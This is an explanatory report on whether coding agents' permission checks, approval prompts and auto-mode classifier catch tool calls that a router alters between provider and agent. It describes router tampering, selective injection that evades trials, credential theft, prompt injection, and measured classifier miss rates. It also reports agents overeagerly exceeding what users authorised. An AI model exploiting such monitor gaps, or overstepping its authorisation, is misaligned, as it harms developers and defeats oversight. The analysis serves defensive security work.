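# Whether permission systems in autonomous coding agents still work when model output is altered before it arrives

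## How coding agents act and where permission checks sit

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands in a software repository. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The model usually runs on a company's servers, but the agent typically runs on the developer's own computer and can access much of what the developer can, including source code, passwords and the network. A wrong command can delete a week's work or publish a secret. Coding agents therefore have permission systems, which are local checks that determine which of the model's proposed actions run immediately, which wait for approval and which never run.

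The checks test whether an action is acceptable, but not whether the model proposed it. Many developers reach the model through a router, a service that forwards requests and responses and can read and change both. If a router changes a response, the agent's checks evaluate an action that the model never proposed.

### The agent loop

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is everything except the model, including the loop that calls it, the tools, the handling of context and the permission checks. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system in the study, has a harness of only about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a shell.

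According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code works in a loop. The agent sends the model the developer's request, a system prompt, definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is the structured part of a response that names an action and its arguments, such as a shell command to run or a file to edit. The agent runs each call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until a response arrives with no tool calls.

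In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first calls the shell tool to run the test suite, and the agent returns three failures. The model then calls tools to read the source file and the test file. Next it calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, which pass. It finishes with a sentence of plain text on the fourth turn. A larger task can chain dozens of calls. Codex runs a similar loop. OpenAI explains that the command-line program sends HTTP requests to the company's Responses API, and that the prompt grows as the conversation does.

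The model only outputs structured text, which the agent carries out on the developer's machine. Anyone who controls the text that reaches the agent can therefore determine what the agent tries to do.

### Routers and encrypted connections

The provider is the company or service that runs the model and produces the original response. An agent can connect to the provider directly, but sending its traffic through a router takes only a few settings. In *Claude Code*, Cloudflare's setup guide for its AI Gateway, the developer changes the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests. Every request then passes through the gateway, and the developer starts the agent with the same command as before. The gateway can also hold the provider's key, so the key on the developer's machine can be a placeholder.

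Developers use routers for ordinary reasons, such as usage logs, caching, rate limits and keeping credentials in one place. Routers are also common. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source router LiteLLM has roughly 40,000 GitHub stars and more than 240 million downloads of its packaged image. OpenRouter, a commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

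Encryption does not protect the response from a router placed between the agent and the provider. Web traffic travels over TLS (transport-layer security), which encrypts data between two endpoints and lets the client verify the server by its certificate. The agent's TLS session ends at the router, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, and the router opens a separate session to the provider. The response is encrypted on both connections but is plain text inside the router. The connections can both work correctly, and the certificate that the agent verifies is genuine. It is the router's own certificate, because the developer gave the agent the router's address.

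TLS protects the traffic from strangers on the network but not from the router, which is one of the endpoints. Fu and colleagues stress that the router doesn't have to break any encryption, since the user has authorized it to read the traffic. It has access to the prompts, the repository content, the tool calls and any credentials in the traffic. Xie and colleagues note that the agent cannot tell from outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute. A rewritten tool call can be well-formed and pass a format check, and a coding agent then runs it with the developer's authority.

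### The response produced and the response delivered

Fu and colleagues give this a compact notation. The agent sends a request $q$ against a conversation history $h$, and the provider returns a response $r$, which has two parts:

$$r = \langle r^{\text{txt}}, r^{\text{act}} \rangle$$

Here $r^{\text{txt}}$ is the explanation the developer reads, and $r^{\text{act}}$ is the action: the tools called, their arguments and their order. The router then delivers $\tilde{r} = \rho(q, h, r)$, where $\rho$ stands for whatever the router does. An honest router delivers $\tilde{r} = r$. When $\tilde{r}$ differs from $r$, the agent has received altered output. On a direct connection to the provider, the response produced and the response delivered are the same, which is probably why agent designs seldom distinguish them.

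Only the action, $r^{\text{act}}$, changes the repository, but a developer following along may read mostly the text. A small change to $r^{\text{act}}$ can therefore have a large effect while the accompanying explanation still makes sense.

This report uses one invented example from here on. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a small JavaScript project. The model produces one tool call, which runs the test suite, and a sentence saying that it will look into the failure. The agent receives the same sentence, but with a different tool call, which installs a package that the model never named. The package is a harmless library for formatting dates, but the project now contains outside code that neither the developer nor the model chose.

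### Prompt injection, compromised models and altered output

The same unwanted install could come about in other ways, and the remedies differ.

In prompt injection, someone places text in what the model reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, to change what the model generates. For example, a comment in the repository might contain an instruction to install the date library. If the model follows it, the model itself produces the call, so in the notation above, $r^{\text{act}}$ already contains the install and the router delivers it unaltered.

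A compromised model or provider looks the same from the agent's side. The unwanted call is again in $r$ from the start, but here the fault lies in the model or the service that runs it. Fu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both exclude this case and assume an honest provider.

When a model's output is altered before it reaches the agent, the model has received no misleading input and has proposed a sensible action. Training the model to resist injected instructions does not help here, because the change happens after the model has responded.

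Altered output and prompt injection are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, because a router can change requests as well as responses. If the router adds an instruction to the request, the model may produce the install itself, which makes this a prompt injection carried out through the router. A safeguard that only compares the delivered response with the one the model produced would find no difference. Xie and colleagues therefore define a faithful relay as one that delivers both the request to the provider and the response to the agent unchanged.

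### Judging an action and judging its origin

A permission check determines whether an action is allowed based on the tool, command, file path or network address involved. A rule, a person or another model makes the decision. An origin check instead tests whether the tool call is the one the model produced.

A local permission check has the delivered response $\tilde{r}$, the user's settings and perhaps the conversation so far, but not the model's original response $r$. Suppose the model asks for the date library in one session and a router inserts the request in another, and the agent receives exactly the same thing both times. A check with identical inputs has no basis for treating the sessions differently, so it will allow both installs or block both, however strict its rule is. Careless alteration may leave a clue that an alert reviewer can act on, such as an explanation that does not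 fit the command, but a response without such a mismatch could still have been altered.

An origin check has the opposite weakness. It would pass every call that a model produced under prompt injection, because the call did come from the model. A system exposed to both dangers needs both checks. Fu and colleagues find that the client-side safeguards in use, from permission prompts to response review, all rest on the assumption that the response being examined is what the provider sent.

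Permission checks can still block harmful calls inserted by a router. If a developer forbids all package installs, that rule also blocks the inserted install. Each layer's value against a router depends on what it does with a call based on its content, regardless of who wrote it.

### The layers a tool call meets

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In practice, several mechanisms cover both. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code applies its own mechanisms, and the inserted install can go through them in the same order.

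Hooks are the first check. A hook is code, written by the developer or their organization, that runs at a fixed point in the loop. In this case it runs before a tool does and can deny the call. A team might write a hook that denies any new package not on its approved list, which would block the date library. Without such a hook, the call goes on to the next check.

A deny rule blocks a named action in every permission mode, whatever the other settings permit and even when a hook has approved the call. A rule against package installs would stop the date library, but it would also stop legitimate installs. Anthropic points out that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt can influence what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Altered output therefore cannot loosen a rule, however it is worded. However, a rule for shell commands matches the text of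 the command. Anthropic cautions that such a rule covers the usual way of writing a command and is not a security boundary around the program that the command starts.

If no deny rule matches, Claude Code looks for an ask rule, which sends the call to the developer even in the most permissive mode. It then checks the permission mode, which decides which actions run without asking. `bypassPermissions` mode approves the install. `acceptEdits` mode approves only file edits and a few filesystem commands, so the install goes to the next step. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the call in place of the developer.

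Allow rules approve any action they match, so their effect depends on how broadly the developer wrote them. A rule that permits every package manager command lets the agent install the date library without a prompt, while a rule that permits only the test command does not. Developers also add allow rules as they work, because a permission prompt can include an option to stop asking about similar commands. Claude Code saves that choice for later sessions in the repository.

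If no earlier step has allowed or blocked a call, the system asks a human to decide. The prompt in Anthropic's illustration shows the command, a short description of its purpose and a choice of answers. Our developer might wonder why a failing test calls for a date library. They might just as easily approve it, since repairing tests often involves installing missing packages and the description sounds reasonable. But the description came in the same response as the command, so a router that can change the command can also change the description.

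The sandbox sits beneath all of this. It is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses a command can reach, and it applies regardless of why the command is running. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as combining a sandbox with an approval policy. By default, commands can write only in the current workspace and have no network access, and Codex must get approval before a command goes beyond those limits. Fetching the date library requires a network connection, so the install stops and the developer or a reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, switching to the reviewing agent changes who answers such requests but not the sandbox's limits.

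Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no review. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, OpenAI shows 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer saw the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. These figures describe everyday work, with no suggestion of tampering. If the router had changed an edit to a source file instead of adding an install, the edit would normally have been among the 93 percent of actions that get no review. Cursor says its agent also changes workspace files without approval, except for configuration files, and saves the changes to disk immediately.

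### Permission modes in four products

The table below draws on current documentation: Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions), Cursor's *Run Modes* and OpenCode's *Permissions*. The entries in the last column come from applying the documented rules to the example, not from tests, and assume that the developer has added no rule or hook that covers package installs.

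| Product | Mode | What runs unasked | The inserted install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | File reads in the working directories, read-only commands | Developer decides |
| Claude Code | `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits, common filesystem commands | Developer decides |
| Claude Code | `plan` | Reads, plus commands the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Classifier decides, or else the developer |
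| Claude Code | `auto` | Everything, subject to background safety checks | Classifier decides |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | Reads and pre-approved tools; the mode denies anything that would prompt | Claude Code denies it |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Everything but a short list of exceptions, such as deleting critical directories | Runs |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Reads, edits and routine commands in the workspace | Developer decides |
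| Codex | Auto-review | The same | Reviewing agent decides |
| Codex | Full access | Everything, including network use and edits to any file | Runs |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Allow-listed calls and shell commands that fit in the sandbox; a classifier reviews the rest | Can run in the sandbox |
| Cursor | Allowlist | Allow-listed calls, plus supported shell commands if sandboxing is on | Developer decides, or it runs in the sandbox |
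| Cursor | Run Everything | Every tool call | Runs |
| OpenCode | `build` agent | Everything except reads of `.env` files, which often hold secrets | Runs |
| OpenCode | `plan` agent | The same, without file edits outside a folder for plans | Runs |

Cursor's sandbox allows the install because its default network setting opens a list of addresses that developers commonly need, including the public registries for JavaScript packages. An install that uses only those addresses and the permitted folders can run without involving the classifier or the developer. Codex and Cursor both have a sandbox and a second-model reviewer, but they treat the same command differently because they set different network limits. Cursor describes its run modes as best-effort guardrails and does not present them as a hard security boundary.

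OpenCode has agents with different rules where the other products have modes. Its `plan` agent denies edits but allows shell commands, so despite its name it is not read-only, and an install would still run. A developer can change this with one line that makes every shell command wait for approval. OpenCode applies the last rule that matches, so a later permission can override an earlier prohibition, whereas in Claude Code a matching deny rule always applies. OpenCode also has a separate kind of policy that can only deny, which an organization can use to block a command that a repository's own settings would allow.

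Many developers never change the mode they start in. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code in auto mode by default. Cursor has recommended Auto-review as the default since version 3.6 in May 2026, a week after it deprecated the mode that asked every time. Codex starts version-controlled projects with access to the workspace and asks before going outside it, while OpenCode starts by allowing nearly everything. With those settings, only Codex would reliably ask a person about the date library.

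## What Claude Code's prompts and auto mode catch when output is genuine

The more closely a developer reads a permission prompt, the better it protects the project. Anthropic has published figures on this for Claude Code, and error rates for auto mode, in which a classifier answers in the developer's place. No router altered the model's output in these measurements, so they show what the two checks catch under ordinary conditions.

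### How often people approve

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* quotes the company as saying that many users click through "reflexively".

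A high approval rate doesn't prove this. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret, because auto mode became available between the two dates and the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

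Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users rejected 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. Users are evidently willing to refuse when they see the whole plan before work starts. But rejecting a plan often just means asking for changes, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

### The test with 1,053 developers

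Measuring users' attention directly requires sessions in which a dangerous command is certain to appear. Anthropic's controlled test used 1,053 paid developers, who did not know what behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the test changed only the text of one permission prompt, replacing the real command with a clearly dangerous one. A vendor recorded whether the developer approved it.

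Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that the tester approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so combining the two would have stopped 943 and still let 110 dangerous commands through.

About 17 percent of testers caught the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce the testers' decline, although testers who read little may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since about five in six testers missed the command even near the start.

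Paid testers may have had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6 percent could understate how careful those developers are. But the command was obvious, and the date library from the earlier example would be much harder to notice.

As with altered output, the command on the screen in the test was not one the model had proposed, so the test gives a rough idea of how often a person would stop a blatantly dangerous command inserted by a router. However, a router could also rewrite the explanation next to the command, which the test did not do.

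Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode, according to @IT. The company graded harmful actions by severity, with deleting rows from a production database at level 7. Unrequested actions at level 7 or above appeared in 6.3 percent of cases under manual approval and 2.4 percent under auto mode. The article does not give the total behind these percentages, so the ratio is more informative than either figure alone. Users also chose their own modes, and those who approve by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems, which would raise their rate however well they review.

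### What developers report about their own approvals

Developers' own accounts of their habits are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 79 percent of whom used Claude Code. Asked about seven types of action, 64 percent of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

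Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Approving actions this way is a weakness because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reads.

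Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they don't treat the relationship as causal. Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they showed no sign of adding other safeguards to compensate.

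Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, less often approved four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only 20 percent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have little to consult if they later suspected that a command had not come from the model.

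The percentages describe this sample, not developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated responses. The answers are also self-reported. They show that respondents know they approve some actions without looking closely, but don't measure how many harmful actions they let through.

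### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a middle path for developers who want to leave a long task running. Some had been turning off permission checks, which removed both the interruptions and the protection. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing evidence that it caught more dangerous commands than people did. Developers who had pinned another mode kept it.

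Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review, and it runs actions that match the developer's allow rules. It also approves edits inside the project directory, because the developer can check them later in version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

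The classifier reviews writes to paths that Anthropic lists as protected, such as those holding the repository's internal state and the agent's own configuration, even if an allow rule matches. Claude Code also suspends the broadest allow rules when a session enters auto mode, because a rule that permits any shell command, for example, would keep the most dangerous actions from reaching the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

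The classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and documentation from September names Sonnet 5 as the default. It works in two stages:

1. The model reads the session and outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. This clears many harmless actions that the first stage flagged.

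Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code withholds the model's own explanations, the descriptions attached to tool calls and the results that tools return. An explanation might lead the classifier to treat a bad action as safe, and a tool result might contain injected instructions. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

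If a router alters a response, a reassuring description can mislead a person at a prompt but, under this design, not the classifier, which never receives it. But the classifier also can't detect a mismatch between the explanation and the command, and it has little evidence of where the details of a call came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, and the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a tool's output or made it up. Anthropic accepted that limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

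Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules. Hard blocks come first, and nothing can override them. Soft blocks come next, and listed exceptions or a user's explicit request for the specific action can override them. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, which overwrites shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

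By default, the exceptions cover packages the project already declares. The inserted date library is not one of them, and the developer asked only for a repair to a failing test. These are grounds for the classifier to block the install, but it might instead treat a missing package as an ordinary part of the repair and allow it.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a denial and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. A run with no user present originally ended at that point, but under the September documentation the action doesn't run and the agent continues. These limits are meant for an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, and they don't stop a single inserted call that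 the classifier approves.

### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on three sets of actions. The first contained ordinary tool calls by its employees, which show how often auto mode interrupts ordinary work. The second contained real cases of overeager behavior, in which the model tried to do more than the user had authorized. The third contained artificial attempts to send sensitive data out of the system.

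| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission for a force push.

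Anthropic treats the 17 percent miss rate as the best measure of the remaining risk. That rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

An outside test produced much higher rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts for infrastructure tasks in April. Each prompt made the user's purpose clear but underspecified the target, the possible damage or the level of risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

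Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped, partly because its classifier does not check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8 percent of all actions. The classifier would not check such an edit if a router had altered it, either. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

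Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Their prompts were deliberately ambiguous, and most of the misses Anthropic found also involved ambiguity about what the user had authorized. The 89 percent from August came from clearly dangerous commands. Together, the tests suggest that auto mode is good at stopping blatant harm but much less reliable with actions that are harmful only in some contexts. The inserted date library is closer to the second kind. The March and April figures predate the move to Sonnet 5, so the current classifier may do better.

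Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in these results, advises in its design post against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. It also concedes that the mode may be a step backward for someone who examines every action, though the August test suggests that few people do. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

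### The threats auto mode was built for

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action:

- The model is overeager and goes further than the user would approve.
- The model makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a temporary one.
- Prompt injection redirects the model.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own.

None of the four cases covers a response altered in transit. In each, the dangerous call comes from the model, and Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to the first two. Anthropic notes, however, that blocking works regardless of what caused the action. A July 2026 experiment tested auto mode on altered output.

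Where the classifier runs could also matter. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that the classifier has run on the server by default since September 19, including for sessions that use gateways. A classifier on the server might review the call the model produced, while the agent runs the call it received. Anthropic's design post predates the change and does not cover this question.

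Results on prompt injection are a poor guide to how permission systems handle altered output. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios against three Claude models running auto mode, and Willison quotes the finding that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. He still doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to use.

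An injection has to get past three defenses. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the model about suspicious text, the model may ignore the injected instruction, and the classifier may block the resulting call. The score of zero reflects all three, but only the classifier can act on a response altered in transit.

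## How often routers alter output: the April 2026 survey of 428 routers

Some routers alter tool calls in ordinary use. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers and found 9 that injected malicious code into responses. Their survey, published in April, covered free and resold services, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so its rates are a poor guide to large commercial routers or the gateways companies run for their own staff.

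### Who uses routers and why

Developers use routers to reach many models with one key, to switch providers when one fails, and to pay less. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) cites OpenRouter's own figures of 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. An outside estimate put OpenRouter's earlier traffic at nearly 2 percent of all the tokens that language models process worldwide. The payments company Ramp found that roughly half of the buyers in OpenRouter's product category bought from it.

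Most of the popular agents can connect to a router. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 applications that use OpenRouter most. In 25 of them, a person uses an agent or chat interface for which a custom connection makes sense, and 23 of those accept the user's own key or a custom address. That is 92 percent, although the paper's abstract gives roughly 88 percent. This figure doesn't measure how many users choose a router. It is also probably an overestimate, because every application on the list already worked with OpenRouter.

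Regional limits are another reason developers use routers. Developers in China, Russia and Iran, for example, cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that serve such regions. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17, and 4 had shut down by the time of writing. OpenRouter is not a shadow API because it discloses where it sends requests.

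Router operators can use existing software instead of writing their own. Eleven of the 17 resellers ran on open-source software for pooling and redistributing model access, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. Luo and colleagues report that New API has more than 40,000 GitHub stars.

Some of the free supply comes from chat websites and coding tools that offer limited free use. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that repackage such access as an API, 93.0 percent of them created in 2026. These projects connect to the underlying services by 1,588 routes, 210 of which convert the model's plain text into structured tool calls because the original product doesn't supply them in the form an agent needs. Routers can therefore change a response substantially without malice, which complicates any test that expects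 the delivered response to match the original exactly.

### How the survey detected tampering

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in online shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400, all free, from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes four steps for each router:

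1. The researchers registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They connected a coding agent in an isolated environment and gave it tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files. Some tasks came from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.
3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
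4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

A router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. The date library from the earlier example would not have counted, since no attacker controls it.

The researchers also sent bait credentials through the routers. Some were keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, set up so that any later use would be visible. Another was the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether.

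This procedure probably undercounts tampering because it identifies altered output by its effects, and none of the four steps compares a response with the provider's original. A small change to a source file might have gone unnoticed. The researchers also saw only a limited number of responses from each router, and they acknowledge that a router may have tampered under conditions they did not encounter.

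### What the routers did

| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) | All routers (428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) | 9 (2.1%) |
| Injected it selectively | 0 | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) | 17 (4.0%) |
| Took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |

Two of the nine injecting routers tampered only some of the time. One targeted sessions in high-autonomy mode, in which most or all actions run without a person's approval. A router that tampers selectively can leave output unaltered during a developer's trial, so a clean trial is only weak evidence that the router doesn't tamper.

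More routers misused credentials than altered tool calls. The survey counted a router as using a cloud credential only if later AWS activity showed that someone had used it, so the count excludes routers that only kept a copy. The theft from the wallet came to less than $50. Permission systems offer little protection against credential theft, because a router can copy a secret without changing anything the agent receives.

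Later papers give different totals for the routers that misused credentials. Luo and colleagues cite 17, while Fu and colleagues cite 18 that "abuse in-transit credentials". The 18 appears to combine the 17 routers that used cloud credentials with the one that emptied the wallet. Liu and colleagues list these two results separately in their abstract and give no total, so 18 is correct only if the router that emptied the wallet was not among the 17. It is also unclear from the headline counts whether any router both injected code and misused a credential, so adding 9 and 18 would not give a reliable number of harmful routers.

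### What the rates can and cannot estimate

In the survey, 3.6 percent of paid routers altered output, compared with 2.0 percent of free ones, but the paid figure comes from a single router. A second would have raised it to 7.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.1 to 18 percent for paid routers and 0.9 to 3.9 percent for free ones, so the survey can't establish which group is more dangerous. It does show that paid routers can alter output too.

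Those intervals account only for chance. They don't describe the wider market, because the researchers took the routers they found in particular marketplaces and communities instead of drawing a random sample. Two software packages, New API and Sub2API, dominate the free group. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the paper explicitly excludes enterprise and invitation-only routers. The 2.1 and 3.6 percent figures therefore don't estimate the risk at OpenRouter, at a cloud company's gateway or at a router that a company runs itself.

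A company with a public identity and contracts has more to lose from tampering than an anonymous seller, so it may be less likely to tamper deliberately. But if an intruder took over a large router, the damage could reach many more people.

The rates also do not measure a developer's chance of receiving altered output, because the survey counts each router once regardless of how many people use it, and an injecting router may not alter every response.

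Some of the nine routers may not have altered the output themselves, because routers can pass requests to other routers. In one example from the paper, a developer buys access from a reseller, who gets it from a wholesaler, who sends the requests through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. The developer chooses only the first service and can't see the others. Malicious code inserted anywhere along such a chain would arrive through the router that the developer or researcher had chosen.

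### A later survey of 20 routers

A smaller survey in November found no injected code. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They requested code and setup instructions, then screened the responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. The screening flagged 91 of 3,332 router responses, and manual review found all 91 harmless.

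This result is compatible with the April survey. If 2.1 percent of routers injected code, a sample of 20 would contain no such router about two times in three. The samples also came from different parts of the market, because Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by credit card or PayPal, which ruled out many sellers that the April survey would have reached.

The tests also differed. The November requests were independent of one another, contained no secrets and triggered no commands, so a router that tampers only with real agent sessions might not have acted during this test. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling their rates with those from agent studies for these reasons. The denominators also differ, since zero in 3,332 is per response and 9 in 428 is per router.

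Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that had disabled tools. One router returned 24 of them, and all 30 named a harmless placeholder tool. The official APIs returned none, and none appeared when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. They could not determine whether the routers added the calls, the models ignored the restriction, or a conversion between formats produced them. An agent can reject such a call without knowing where it came from, because its own request permitted no tools. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing tool permissions in the agent instead of relying on the router to respect them.

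### How many sessions ran without approval

Liu and colleagues built a research router and used it to deliver altered calls to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Depending on the type of alteration, 99.6 or 100 percent arrived in a valid form, and none of the four agents checked whether the response was the provider's original. These figures measure only compatibility. An altered call does no damage until an agent runs it, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have blocked these calls. The paper separately tests three client-side defenses.

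Two decoy studies in the same paper give some idea of how often a person would have had the chance to refuse. In the first, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, in traffic that included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or an unrelated person had reused the key, or whether it had ended up somewhere in a longer chain.

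For the second study, the researchers set up poorly secured decoy routers on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and other services eventually began sending real users' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, and the researchers could see 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The users could not know that their requests passed through a decoy.

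Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that all 440 of those sessions exposed a path for running shell commands. In 401 of them (91 percent), tool calls were approved automatically, so even an obviously altered command could have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The 401 figure counts sessions open to this tampering, whether or not it occurred.

The 91 percent figure comes from people whose traffic reached insecure routers, and they may take more risks than other developers. Some of the sessions may also have been automated jobs with nobody present to approve anything. Fu and colleagues state that most users run coding agents in their highest-autonomy mode. The decoy study is consistent with that claim but can't establish it for developers in general.

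Some of the 401 sessions with automatic approval may still have had a sandbox. The paper uses "yolo" for any session in which tool calls run without confirmation, whereas the Codex setting with that nickname removes both the approvals and the sandbox. OpenAI labels that setting "not recommended". Inside OpenAI, most Codex Desktop use, measured in tokens, is in Auto-review mode, which also spares people most approval prompts but keeps the sandbox.

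## When a trusted router or setting is taken over: LiteLLM and a Claude Code flaw

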